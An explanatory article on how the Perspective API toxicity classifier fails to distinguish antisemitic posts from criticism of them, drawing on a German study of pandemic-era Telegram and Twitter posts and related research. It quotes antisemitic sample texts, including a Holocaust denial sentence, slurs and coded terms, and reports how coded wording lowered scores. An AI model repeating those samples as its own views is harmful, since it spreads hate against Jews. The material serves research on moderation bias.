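# Stance blindness in toxicity classifiers: why criticism of antisemitism can score higher than antisemitism

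## What toxicity scores measure, and what stance means

A toxicity classifier is a trained model that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or threatening. One of the most widely used is Perspective API, a free service of Google and its unit Jigsaw. In *How toxic is antisemitism?*, Mihaljević and Steffen (2023) ran it on German social media posts from the COVID-19 pandemic. One sentence in those posts called the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity and in its consequences for the world. Perspective gave it 0.93 out of 1 for "identity attack", the score for hateful comments about who someone is. Another sentence, "The Holocaust did not happen", got 0.07 on the same score.

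A newspaper that hid every comment scoring above 0.5 for identity attack would have hidden the remark about history and published the denial. The suspected fault is stance blindness, the classifier's failure to distinguish texts that endorse an idea from texts that reject it.

### What the number means

Perspective opened in 2017 and closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that it has had over 1,000 partners and handled almost two billion requests a day. A site sends in a text and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for each "attribute" it asks about, which is a quality a reader might perceive in the text. Mihaljević and Steffen chose five attributes whose definitions overlap with antisemitism.

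| Attribute | How Perspective defines it |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | A "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment, likely to make people leave the discussion |
| Severe toxicity | A "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful comment", or one very likely to drive a user away for other reasons; reacts much less to mild cases such as friendly swearing |
| Insult | An "insulting, inflammatory, or negative comment" about a person or group |
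| Threat | A stated intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on a person or group |
| Identity attack | "Negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity" |

The service also scores profanity and sexually explicit language, which matter less here.

A toxicity score estimates how people would perceive a comment, not how much harm it does. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, that a score of 0.7 means seven in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. Under the service's own definition, a swear word that everybody finds rude can correctly score higher than a polite conspiracy theory that half the audience fails to recognise as one.

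Even so, the classifier malfunctioned on the Holocaust pair. Taken at face value, the two scores mean that 93 in 100 readers would see an identity attack in the sentence about contempt for humanity, and only 7 in 100 would see one in the Holocaust denial. Mihaljević and Steffen did not poll readers, but it seems very unlikely that a poll would produce those results.

The seven-in-ten interpretation is too generous in any case. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and concluded that its scores do not correspond to severity, prevalence or agreement among annotators. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic, a much higher share than in any real comment section. If a score of 0.7 is exactly right on that set, the odds that such a comment is toxic are 7 to 3. On a forum where one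 comment in twenty is toxic and everything else is the same, the odds become 7/3 × 1/19, or 7 to 57, so only about 11% of the comments that score 0.7 are toxic.

The score is therefore unreliable as a percentage. It could still rank texts reasonably well by how many readers would object to them, which is all that most uses of Perspective need, but it ranks the Holocaust pair in the wrong order.

Other features of Perspective also affect the evidence on stance. It scores each text alone, without information about the speaker, the target or the comment that the text answers. It also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues found missing from the published documentation. A post that quotes a slander at length before rebutting it could therefore get its score from the slander. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When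 researchers ran a well-known collection of test prompts through a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Studies from different years may therefore disagree only because they used different versions of the model.

### From a score to a decision

A score has no effect until somebody chooses a threshold, the value above which a site flags a text, hides it or sends it to a human. Common choices run from 0.5 upwards. A score of 0.5 means the model rates toxic and non-toxic as equally likely. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of advice on technology-facilitated abuse, counted Reddit comments as positive from just above 0.5. Jigsaw recommended higher thresholds. A copy of its guidance kept by the moderation tool ModsysML suggests that social scientists try 0.7 or 0.9, and *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test on German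 newspaper comments, gives the recommended range as 0.7 to 0.9. In VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, Jigsaw said that most customers, including the New York Times, stayed within that range. Several studies that Mihaljević and Steffen cite use 0.8 on severe toxicity to pick out the worst posts. Researchers often don't explain their choice, a practice that *Bye Bye Perspective API* criticizes.

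For the Holocaust pair, any identity attack threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 flags the sentence about history but not the denial.

Sites handle flagged comments differently. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a comment system with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, the system keeps it off the page until a moderator has looked at it. An add-on for the forum software Discourse, with a suggested threshold of 0.85, can ask writers whether they are sure they want to post something potentially toxic. Staffing also affects how sites use the scores. In the guidance that ModsysML reproduces, a platform with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest, while a large publisher could have people read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3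 and 0.7, where the model's predictions are uncertain.

Toxicity classifiers were meant to be used with human oversight. Conversation AI, the developers' research site, advises against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". A false flag may therefore mean no more than an irritating pop-up or an hour's delay for a critic of antisemitism, but it does more harm on a site where nobody reviews flagged comments.

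Two rates describe the errors at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags as harmful, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, link the first to over-moderation and the second to under-moderation. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

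Both rates depend on what counts as harmful. Toxicity includes all kinds of rudeness, whereas hate speech, as Hartmann and colleagues use the term, discriminates against people as members of a group. Calling a Holocaust denier a disgusting idiot is toxic by Perspective's definition, so a high toxicity score is correct, but moderators who want to remove only hate speech will still consider the flag a mistake. Identity attack is closer to hate speech, so researchers often use it as a stand-in.

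### Stance, counter-speech, use and mention

Stance is the attitude that a text takes to the idea it discusses. The labels in the German study come from the *Annotation scheme and guide* of Digitaler Hass, a Berlin research project on online antisemitism, racism and conspiracy theories. Annotators use the guide to mark each relevant text as affirmative, critical, or neutral/unclear. A post that describes the world as a stage for Freemasons and Zionists is affirmative, while a tweet that argues against the old charge that Jews cause pandemics is critical. The guide's example of an unclear text is a fragment about a neighbour "who believes the Jews are to blame for the pandemic", which doesn't show the writer's own view. People find such cases hard too, so a classifier's errors on them are understandable.

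Annotators first decide whether a text "articulates" antisemitism, then record its stance. A critical text that repeats an antisemitic claim to reject it therefore gets the same main label, "antisemitism", as an affirmative one, which can mislead readers of the results.

Counter-speech is speech that answers or opposes hateful speech. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one person complains that schools are force-feeding children Islam and another replies, "I haven't seen anything like this."

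Much counter-speech has to repeat what it opposes, and philosophers of language have long distinguished mentioning words in this way from using them. To use a word is to say something with it in one's own voice, as in "Bananas have a peel." To mention it is to talk about the word, or about someone having said it, as in "'Bananas' has 7 letters." Gligorić and colleagues apply this distinction to hate speech. In their example, "Jews are born greedy" uses the slander, while "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions it. Both sentences contain the same four words, and online writers often leave out the quotation marks that would help tell them apart.

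Some texts that criticise antisemitism also mention a slander, but others don't. The sentence about the Holocaust's contempt for humanity quotes nobody and repeats no slander, yet it scored 0.93. A writer can also quote a slander with approval ("my grandfather always said, and he was right..."). A model could therefore learn to recognise quotation perfectly and still misjudge stance.

### Explicit, encoded and post-Holocaust antisemitism

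Most research on online antisemitism starts from IHRA's *non legally binding working definition of antisemitism* (2024), which the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental organisation, adopted in 2016. It describes antisemitism as a particular perception of Jews that can be expressed as hatred of them, and gives examples. People dispute how the definition applies to criticism of Israel. The text exempts criticism similar to that made of any other country, but AJC's *IHRA Working Definition of Antisemitism* (2020), which supports the definition, acknowledges that some people find the examples about Israel the most controversial.

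The definition is too general for labelling thousands of posts. Steffen, Mihaljević and colleagues extended it in *Codes, Patterns and Shapes of Contemporary Online Antisemitism and Conspiracy Narratives* to cover two forms that flourished during the pandemic.

Encoded antisemitism attacks "globalists", high finance, the Rothschilds or George Soros without mentioning Jews or Israel, and leaves the reader to infer that Jews are meant. A single code word is not enough for the label, since people also discuss Soros or Wall Street for ordinary reasons. Post-Holocaust antisemitism names Jews openly but exploits their status as victims, typically by equating the writer's grievance with Nazi persecution. One example from the corpus is "The MASK now becomes the Yellow Star of the unvaccinated!" The remaining category, explicit antisemitism, attacks Jews by name. In one Telegram post, the writer asks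 "What has the Jew done to us?" and then blames Jewish corporations for supposedly poisonous vaccines.

Antisemitic posts and criticism of them differ in vocabulary, which complicates any test of stance. An antisemite who uses coded language may never write an identity term (a word such as "Jews" that names a group), but someone who objects to the post will probably use one in the first line.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

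The Holocaust pair could serve to illustrate three different claims, and they are far apart in strength.

The weakest claim is that a classifier wrongly flags some counter-speech. To establish it, a researcher needs a sample of counter-speech, a stated threshold and a count of the flags, but doesn't need to score any hateful texts. Any text classifier will probably make this mistake sometimes, so the interesting result is how often it does.

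Stance blindness is a stronger claim, because it compares how a classifier treats critical and affirmative texts. If a classifier scores 100 of each on the same subject, and a threshold of 0.7 flags 80 affirmative texts and 20 critical ones, it wrongly flags 20 critical texts but still separates the stances fairly well. If it flags 50 of each, and the two counts stay equal as the threshold changes, it is blind to stance. A site cannot fix this by changing the threshold, since any threshold that lets through more critical texts lets through just as many more antisemitic ones.

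The strongest claim is inversion, which means that critical texts score higher than affirmative ones. In the imaginary sample, the threshold would flag perhaps 60 critical texts and 40 affirmative ones. A measure that covers all thresholds is the probability that a randomly chosen affirmative text scores higher than a randomly chosen critical one. This probability is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for a stance-blind one. Below 50%, the order is inverted, and the scores are worse than chance at identifying the antisemitic text.

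Scores and stance labels are enough to show an inversion in a set of posts, but not to show that stance affected the scores, because a classifier can rank critics above or below antisemites without registering stance. A model that reacts only to slurs will seem to distinguish the two sides if the antisemites in a sample use slurs and their critics do not. If the antisemites use coded language while the critics write "Jews" and "Nazis", a model that reacts only to those words will rank the critics as more toxic. A convincing test therefore compares texts that are alike in vocabulary, length and tone but differ in what they endorse. The Holocaust pair meets that standard fairly well, since both sentences are short, concern the same event and contain no insult, but it is only one pair, and Mihaljević and Steffen chose it as an illustration.

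## The German study in which critics of antisemitism scored highest

Mihaljević and Steffen, of HTW Berlin, first presented their results at a workshop in Potsdam in September 2022. By then, some German opponents of pandemic restrictions had spent two years comparing themselves to persecuted Jews or blaming the virus on secret elites. Mihaljević and Steffen knew of no service that detected antisemitism automatically, so they tested whether Perspective, which was free and easy to use, could help.

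The researchers had reasons to doubt Perspective before they started. Its developers had released some of their training comments with crowdworkers' ratings. One comment called its targets "occultist blood suckers" and accused Zionists of wanting a third world war. Fifty-four crowdworkers rated it, and its average toxicity was 0.33. A model trained on such ratings will probably give similar comments low scores. Hosseini and colleagues had also found in 2017 that Perspective's scores stayed fairly high when they negated a toxic statement, an early hint that it might handle stance poorly.

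### Where the posts came from

The corpus has 3,642 German posts, about 3,200 from the messaging service Telegram and about 400 from Twitter. The two sets were collected in very different ways.

The team took its Telegram messages from public channels, which broadcast to followers, using a procedure described by Steffen and colleagues. Some channels came from a network analysis of the early mobilisation against pandemic measures, and others from tweets about Querdenken ("lateral thinking"), the main protest movement. The researchers sampled 100 messages from each of 215 channels and kept the 133 with the most relevant material. From these they drew 28,000 messages, removed near-duplicates and short texts, and took a random sample of what was left. They avoided keywords because a search for "Jew" cannot find antisemites who never write the word.

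Mihaljević and Steffen searched a collection of tweets about Querdenken for words related to antisemitism. On Twitter, the people who used such words were mostly complaining about antisemitism, so the Twitter half of the corpus differs greatly from the other half.

| | Telegram | Twitter | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | about 3,200 | about 400 | 3,642 |
| Share in the antisemitism category | 14% | 56% | 19% |
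| *Of the posts in that category:* | | | |
| Affirmative | almost 95% | 16% | 68% |
| Critical | few | over 70% | 24% |
| Encoded | 49% | 23% | 41% |
| Post-Holocaust | 13% | 60% | 29% |
| Explicit | 37% | 17% | 29% |

The antisemitism category contains 679 posts. Based on the percentages, roughly 460 are affirmative, 165 are critical and 50 are neutral or uncertain. Most of the affirmative posts are Telegram messages and the great majority of the critical ones are tweets, so comparing stances in this corpus also largely means comparing platforms, which may differ in length and tone.

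### How reliable the labels are

Nine people labelled the posts, five with a background in political science or sociology and four in data science. A single annotator handled most posts. To check how consistently the team applied the antisemitism label, two annotators each labelled the same 445 posts, and the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If p is the share of posts on which two annotators agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

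kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

If two people each labelled a random 19% of the posts as antisemitic, they would agree by chance on about 69% of all the posts (0.19² + 0.81² ≈ 0.69), mostly because both would leave the same posts unlabelled. An agreement rate of 69% would therefore give a kappa of zero. The team's kappa was 0.84, which under the same assumption means that the annotators agreed on about 95% of the posts. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods, classes values from 0.80 to 0.90 as strong agreement.

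That is a good result for a difficult subject. The annotators had first discussed their conflicting labels in a workshop, and some conflicts concerned how much context to assume. For example, one message described pandemic measures as fascist. Some annotators thought a German writer using the word in this debate was equating the measures with Nazi rule and so playing down the Holocaust. Others thought "fascism" could mean other things.

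The kappa of 0.84 measures agreement only on whether a post belongs in the antisemitism category. Mihaljević and Steffen report no kappa for stance, although their most striking result depends on the stance labels. The annotators also knew that the Telegram messages came from channels full of conspiracy theories, and Steffen and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced how some annotators interpreted messages. They may therefore have labelled an ambiguous sentence "affirmative" more readily on Telegram than they would have on Twitter. This probably affected few posts, since nearly everything antisemitic in those channels really was affirmative, but a kappa for stance would have helped to settle the question.

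### Why "twice as toxic" is misleading

Posts in the study's antisemitism category scored about twice as high as the rest. The median for identity attack was 0.70 inside the category and 0.33 outside it, and for severe toxicity the medians were 0.35 and 0.16. Mihaljević and Steffen infer that Perspective recognises antisemitic content as toxic "on a basic level".

The "antisemitic" category also includes posts that criticize antisemitism, because both kinds of post get the same main label. Posts against antisemitism made up about a quarter of the "antisemitic" posts that scored twice as high.

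A difference would remain without the critics' posts. They are a minority of the category, and their median on identity attack was at most 0.74, so the affirmative posts alone probably have a median not far below 0.70, about double the figure for the rest of the corpus. But the rest of the corpus consists largely of conspiracy channels' messages on other subjects, many of which presumably never mention Jews or Nazis. A classifier that reacted to antisemitism as a topic, regardless of the writer's stance, would produce the same doubling. Only a comparison within the category can show whether Perspective distinguishes affirmative posts from critical ones.

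### Scores by stance

Within the category, posts critical of antisemitism had the highest median score on every attribute except threat. Their medians ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 on those attributes and was 0.34 on threat. Affirmative posts scored about the same as neutral or uncertain ones.

Posts criticising antisemitism had the highest median identity attack score of the three stance groups. Their median therefore can't be lower than the 0.70 for the category as a whole, and it lies between 0.70 and 0.74. A site that flagged every post scoring 0.70 or more on identity attack, the lower end of the range Jigsaw recommended, would have flagged at least half of the posts criticising antisemitism. We can't tell from the medians how many of those flags would have been mistakes, because that depends on how many of the posts were themselves abusive.

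The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of the inversion, which was weaker than the Holocaust pair suggests. On identity attack, the critics' median was at most 0.04 above that of the whole category. On severe toxicity, it was at least 0.10 above, at 0.45 or more compared with 0.35. The critics' lead over the affirmative posts alone must be somewhat larger, because the critics raise the category's median. The critics therefore scored higher than the affirmative posts on both attributes, but the two groups probably differed little on identity attack, the attribute closest to hate speech.

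Mihaljević and Steffen do not report how often a critical post outscored an affirmative one, which would be the most direct measure of an inversion. Two groups can have different medians and still overlap almost completely. With around 165 critical posts, a lead of a few hundredths could also be partly due to chance. The data therefore support stance blindness on identity attack better than they support a strong inversion.

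As a group, the neutral or uncertain posts scored about as high as the affirmative ones, even though the Digitaler Hass guide gives news reports as the typical neutral text, and reports tend to be calmer than Telegram posts about a Jewish plot. Anger among critics cannot explain this. But there were only about 50 of these posts, and some were too fragmentary to judge, so a few may have been antisemitic.

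### The Holocaust pair in full

Mihaljević and Steffen also extracted single sentences and phrases from the corpus that took different stances on a similar topic. They published one such pair, the two sentences about the Holocaust, with all five scores.

| Attribute | The Holocaust was unique in its contempt for humanity and in its consequences | The Holocaust did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.67 | 0.05 |
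| Identity attack | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Threat | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Toxicity | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The threat score of 0.85 is perhaps the strangest, since the sentence is about the past and threatens nobody. The severe toxicity score is also higher than the toxicity score. If the scores were shares of readers, more people would find the sentence extremely hateful than would find it rude or disrespectful at all.

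Mihaljević and Steffen argue that the sentence about contempt for humanity contains no other toxic language, so "side effects can be ruled out". They are right that swearing or insults can't explain its score of 0.93. But the two sentences differ in length and wording as well as stance. In English translation, the sentence about contempt for humanity has sixteen words and the other has five. A classifier could also easily have learned to associate the phrase "contempt for humanity" with hateful comments, whereas the most alarming phrase in the other sentence is "did not happen".

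Both sentences contain the word "Holocaust", so that word alone does not produce a high score. The gap must come from the rest of the wording, its length, or an interaction between them. A better controlled test would score "The Holocaust happened" against "The Holocaust did not happen", and repeat this with dozens of other sentences. Without that, the pair illustrates the result for the corpus but cannot prove that stance caused it. The scores also come from one version of the model, which Jigsaw retrained without announcing it, as Hartmann and colleagues found.

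### Explicit and encoded antisemitism

Sorting the same 679 posts by form produces a more intuitive ranking. Explicit antisemitism scored highest on every attribute, with medians between 0.56 and 0.83, the highest for identity attack. Encoded antisemitism had medians between 0.29 and 0.53. Perspective is designed to detect rude and hateful language, which a post about a secret financial elite may not contain.

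Post-Holocaust antisemitism scored much like encoded antisemitism on all but two attributes. Its median identity attack score was 0.63, compared with 0.53 for encoded antisemitism, and its median severe toxicity score was 0.35, compared with 0.29. Yet most of the post-Holocaust posts came from Twitter users who were criticising Querdenken for its Nazi comparisons, rather than attacking Jews. Mihaljević and Steffen suspect that frequent mentions of Nazis and the Holocaust raised the scores, and they take the result as a sign that both attributes handle stance badly.

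Mihaljević and Steffen also warn that a threshold of 0.5 would miss more than half of the encoded and post-Holocaust posts and around a third of the explicit ones. That cannot be true for identity attack, because the encoded and post-Holocaust posts both had median scores above 0.5 on that attribute. The number of posts missed depends heavily on the attribute used. Among 89 affirmative posts that referred to Jews openly, 85 scored above 0.5 for identity attack but only 60 did for severe toxicity. When they replaced the words for Jews in these posts with coded wording, most of the scores fell.

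So the identity attack score did detect open hatred of Jews, at least at a low threshold. A moderator using that threshold would have flagged nearly all of those 89 posts, but also more than half of the critics' posts.

### What one hashtag did to the scores

Critics and antisemites wrote different posts, which weakens the comparison by stance however carefully the posts are labeled. In another experiment, Mihaljević and Steffen added either "#Juden" ("#Jews") or "#Israel" to the end of all 679 posts in the antisemitism category, left the rest of the text unchanged, and scored the posts again.

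Adding a hashtag raised nearly every score. On average, "#Juden" raised identity attack scores by 0.20 and toxicity scores by 0.08, while "#Israel" raised them by 0.13 and 0.04. In the most extreme cases, a single hashtag added about 0.7 to a post's identity attack score, enough for a site with automatic moderation to go from treating the post as harmless to almost certainly removing it. The hashtags also greatly increased the number of posts scoring above a threshold of 0.5.

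| Share of posts scoring above 0.5 | Original | With "#Israel" | With "#Juden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Toxicity | 49% | 57% | 68% |
| Severe toxicity | 40% | 48% | 59% |

The scores of short posts changed most, while those of posts longer than 2,000 characters hardly changed, perhaps because a single word counts for less in a longer text. The averages therefore understate the hashtag's effect on short posts.

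Some of these increases were reasonable. Adding "#Juden" to an encoded post which claims that a hidden elite invented the pandemic makes it explicit that the supposed culprits are Jews, and a reader would be right to find the post more hateful. In a post that criticises antisemitism, the same hashtag usually just labels the topic. Mihaljević and Steffen do not give separate results for the two stances, so we can't tell how much of the rise was justified. Adding the hashtag to harmless posts about the weather or football would have been a cleaner test.

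Even so, the experiment suggests a plausible mechanism for the stance result. One identity term changed the identity attack score by 0.20 on average, about five times the largest possible gap between the critics' median and that of the whole category. If critics wrote "Jews" more often than antisemites did, that alone could be enough to give them the highest scores. This is quite likely because the keyword search required every tweet in the corpus to contain a word related to antisemitism, whereas Telegram messages did not have to contain one.

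Later summaries of the study also emphasize vocabulary. Steffen and colleagues cite it to show that the service is weak at detecting encoded antisemitism and biased against texts with words such as "jew" or "Israel". The book chapter *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?* warns that the service tends to misclassify texts simply because they address Jewishness or mention Israel.

### What Mihaljević and Steffen concluded

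In the study itself, the researchers went further, concluding that Perspective is "not able to differentiate the stance of texts even at a basic level" and that it reacts more to "(potentially harsh) critiques of antisemitism" than to antisemitic statements. The bracketed concession is important because a harsh critique may deserve a high toxicity score. The researchers still regarded the pattern as a bias that penalises counter-speech and called for more research into its effects on moderation.

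Researchers who collect "antisemitic" posts by taking everything that scores above 0.8, a cut-off several studies have used for severe toxicity, will get a distorted sample. They will miss much of the encoded antisemitism and may include posts that criticise antisemitism instead. Mihaljević and Steffen recommend reviewing the results thoroughly by hand before analysing them further.

Mihaljević and Steffen give moderators the same advice, and add that they should regularly check samples of the classifier's decisions by hand to catch counter-speech that was wrongly penalised. They acknowledge that this is difficult, since reviewers need continuous training to recognise antisemitism, whose codes keep changing, and even specialists disagree about individual posts. They also want platforms to give users a simple way to report errors, so that a critic whose post has been removed can have a person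 review it.

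## Other explanations: angry critics, short tweets and inflated German scores

The critics in the German corpus differed from the antisemites in more than stance. Most of them wrote shorter posts on another platform, they discussed other kinds of antisemitism, and they may have been angrier. Everyone wrote in German, which Perspective scores inaccurately. Some of these differences could have given the critics higher scores even if stance had no effect.

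### Platform and length

Mihaljević and Steffen published percentages for each platform, from which we can estimate counts. On Twitter, for example, 56% of about 400 posts were in the antisemitism category, and a little over 70% of those, or roughly 160 posts, were critical.

| Estimated number of posts | Telegram | Twitter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 425 | 36 | 461 |
| Critical | 6 | 160 | 166 |
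| Neutral or uncertain | 20 | 30 | 50 |

These are estimates from rounded figures, and any of them could be off by ten or so, but it is still clear that stance and platform are almost the same variable in this corpus. Leaving the neutral posts aside, guessing "affirmative" for every Telegram post and "critical" for every Twitter post would be right about 93% of the time.

That matters only if the platform affects the score, and topic could account for much of the gap between platforms. Tweets had a median severe toxicity of 0.29 and Telegram messages 0.18, but more than half of the tweets were about antisemitism, compared with one in seven Telegram messages. Posts about antisemitism scored about twice as high as the rest (0.35 against 0.16), so a roughly even mix of the two would have a median somewhere in the 0.20s on any platform.

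Length is a more serious problem. A standard tweet has at most 280 characters, whereas Steffen and colleagues deliberately removed short texts from the Telegram sample before labelling it. The two halves of the corpus therefore differ in length, and Perspective's scores depend on length. In the hashtag experiment, adding "#Juden" could greatly change the score of a short post but barely changed that of a post of over 2,000 characters. The words "Jews", "Nazis" and "antisemitic" could likewise have a large effect on the score of a critic's two-line tweet. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), a paper on making language models less toxic, compares Perspective's scores for whole documents with the average scores of their pieces and warns that a whole-document score is inaccurate for the pieces.

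A length limit may be an even simpler explanation. If the 501-character limit that Hartmann and colleagues found already applied in 2022, a hashtag at the end of a long post was not scored, which would explain why it had no effect. A Telegram message that opened with greetings and vaccine news, and only mentioned the Rothschilds in its third paragraph, would have been scored only on the greetings and vaccine news, so a low score would not be evidence of how the classifier handles stance.

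By the estimates above, about 30 of the 50 neutral posts were tweets. If platform and length alone explained the critics' higher scores, the neutral posts should have scored between the other two groups, and closer to the critics. Instead, they scored about the same as the affirmative posts. Something besides the platform probably raised the critics' scores, though 50 posts are too few to put much weight on.

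The inversion holds in this corpus, but the corpus can't show that stance caused it. The obvious check is to compare the 36 or so affirmative tweets with the 160 critical ones, since both groups came from the same platform and keyword search, but Mihaljević and Steffen do not report that comparison. With so few affirmative tweets, it would have revealed only a fairly strong inversion, because a completely stance-blind classifier could easily rank the affirmative tweet higher in anywhere from 40% to 60% of random pairings by chance.

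### Coded antisemitism

Explicit antisemitism had a median identity attack score of 0.83, while the critics' median was at most 0.74. The critics outscored antisemitic posts as a whole because those posts also included coded antisemitism, which had a median of 0.53 and made up about half of the antisemitic posts on Telegram.

Mihaljević and Steffen isolated the effect of form by changing how posts referred to Jews without changing the writer's attitude. In the 89 affirmative posts that named Jews openly, they replaced the words for Jews with common antisemitic codes, so that "Judenschwein" ("Jewish pig") became "Globalistenschwein". They also tried triple parentheses, which antisemites put around names to mark them as Jewish.

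| Posts scoring above 0.5, out of 89 | Identity attack | Toxicity | Severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 85 | 69 | 60 |
| "Zionist" | 84 | 59 | 50 |
| "Globalist" | 73 | 49 | 38 |
| Triple parentheses | 85 | 66 | 55 |
| "Satanist Freemason" | 86 | 76 | 67 |

Substituting "globalist" moved more than a third of the flagged posts below the threshold for severe toxicity. "Satanist Freemason" had the opposite effect, probably because "satanist" is itself an ugly word. Stance is identical in every row, so all of these differences come from vocabulary. Most of the posts still scored above 0.5 on identity attack with "globalist" in them, but posts that were coded from the start had a median barely above 0.5, presumably because people who write in code also leave out much of the other abuse.

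A mixture of forms can invert an average even when the classifier gets every like-for-like comparison right. The scores in this table are invented.

| | 100 antisemitic posts | 100 critical posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that name Jews | 40 posts, average 0.85 | 80 posts, average 0.80 |
| Posts that use codes | 60 posts, average 0.50 | 20 posts, average 0.45 |
| All posts | average 0.64 | average 0.73 |

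The antisemites' posts score 0.05 higher than the critics' posts, both among posts that name Jews and among those that don't. The critics' posts still score 0.09 higher overall because twice as many of them name Jews, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

The labels for form suggest that this does not fully explain the result in the German corpus. Most tweets in the antisemitism category were critical, but only 17% of the tweets in that category concerned explicit antisemitism, while 60% concerned Nazi comparisons and other post-Holocaust forms. Weighting each form's median identity attack score by how common the form was on each platform gives 0.64 for Twitter and 0.65 for Telegram. Averaging medians is crude, but it predicts nearly equal scores for the two platforms rather than higher scores for the mostly critical tweets.

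However, the labels may not capture the right thing, because they presumably record which kind of antisemitism a post discusses rather than the words it uses. A critic can discuss encoded antisemitism in plain words. For example, a tweet pointing out that "globalist" is code for Jews concerns encoded antisemitism but names Jews. Sorting the posts by the words they contain might well produce the pattern in the invented table.

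The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the headline result. Perspective scored criticism of antisemitism higher than coded antisemitism, but the published medians are higher for antisemitism that names Jews than for criticism of antisemitism.

### Angry critics

Perspective's toxicity attribute is supposed to measure rudeness. If the critics' tweets were ruder than the antisemitic ones, their higher toxicity scores were correct.

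The German annotators recorded stance but not tone, so nobody can check this from the published results. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of the Chinese network Weibo, uses a codebook that treats stance and toxicity as separate tasks. A comment counts as toxic only if the commenter personally uses an insult, a threat or something similar. Criticism and reports of other people's abuse count as non-toxic. With labels like these, Mihaljević and Steffen could have compared polite critics with polite antisemites.

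Some counter-speech is rude. For *Echoes of Discord* (2025), two doctoral students judged which replies to hate speech were counter-speech, and they agreed well (a kappa of 0.79). One reply labeled counter-speech consists only of the word "Incel."

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, measured this on a much larger scale. They used a language model to sort replies to first-time posters in 104 Reddit hate communities into counter-speech, hate speech and everything else. The model labelled each reply five times, and the researchers kept a label if at least four of the five agreed. They checked 100 of the resulting counter-speech labels by hand, and about 81% were right. On average, counter-speech was 88% more toxic than replies that were neither counter-speech nor hate speech, and 330% more toxic than replies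 in ordinary communities.

The toxicity scores came from Perspective. A stance-blind classifier could give polite critics the same high scores, so using these scores to show that critics are rude is partly circular.

Hickey and colleagues addressed part of this problem by removing block quotations from the counter-speech, replacing common slurs with the word "person", and scoring it again. The averages hardly changed, so quoted slurs can't be the main reason for the high scores. But the researchers left ordinary identity terms in place. Perspective might still give "Jews had nothing to do with it" a high score because of the word "Jews", even though the sentence contains no slur or quotation. The paper's example replies also vary widely in tone. One calls the newcomer a "dipshit", another just says "ok incel", and a third says, "That's a bit of a generalization, don't you think?" The 88%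 probably reflects both real hostility and polite replies that Perspective misjudged, in unknown proportions.

In the same study, replies containing hate speech had the highest average toxicity of all, above counter-speech, so Perspective ranked the two in the right order on English-language Reddit. This shows that the service doesn't produce inversion everywhere. It doesn't prove that Perspective detected stance, because the hateful replies may simply have contained more slurs and insults.

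The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether counter-speech drives newcomers away. They matched 16,513 sets of three newcomers who had posted hate speech and were similar in what they wrote and how active they had been. In each set, one person got no reply, one got counter-speech and one got some other reply. Counter-speech made newcomers 2.0 percentage points less likely to post in another thread of the same community, while hate speech in reply made them 3.1 points more likely to do so.

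The evidence is less clear on whether rude counter-speech works as well as polite counter-speech. For replies that scored below 0.7 for toxicity, the effect was still a drop of 2.0 points. For more toxic replies, the estimate was a rise of 12.7 points, but this could easily be noise (p = 0.13). Toxic counter-speech did attract more toxic answers within the same thread. However, Perspective scored both sides of those exchanges, so a conversation full of identity terms would raise both scores. The newcomers who left also hadn't necessarily changed their minds, since some may have moved to another site.

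Anger could explain the German scores for toxicity and insult quite well. A tweet calling the Querdenken marchers idiots for wearing yellow stars is rude, and a high score is fair. Anger explains the identity attack scores less well, because calling a marcher an idiot insults him for what he did rather than for who he is. Yet the critics had the highest median on that attribute too. Without labels for tone, the critics' lead on toxicity is weak evidence of a fault in the classifier. Their lead on identity attack is better evidence, although that lead may have been small.

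### Inflated German scores

In *Toxic Bias* (2024), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective overestimates the toxicity of German in general. They machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the translations.

Italian tweets on the same subject scored almost the same before and after translation, which suggests that the gap comes from Perspective rather than from a translation program toning down swearing and slang. The results were similar when the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English. Even German Wikipedia summaries, which are unlikely to contain profanity, scored higher than English ones.

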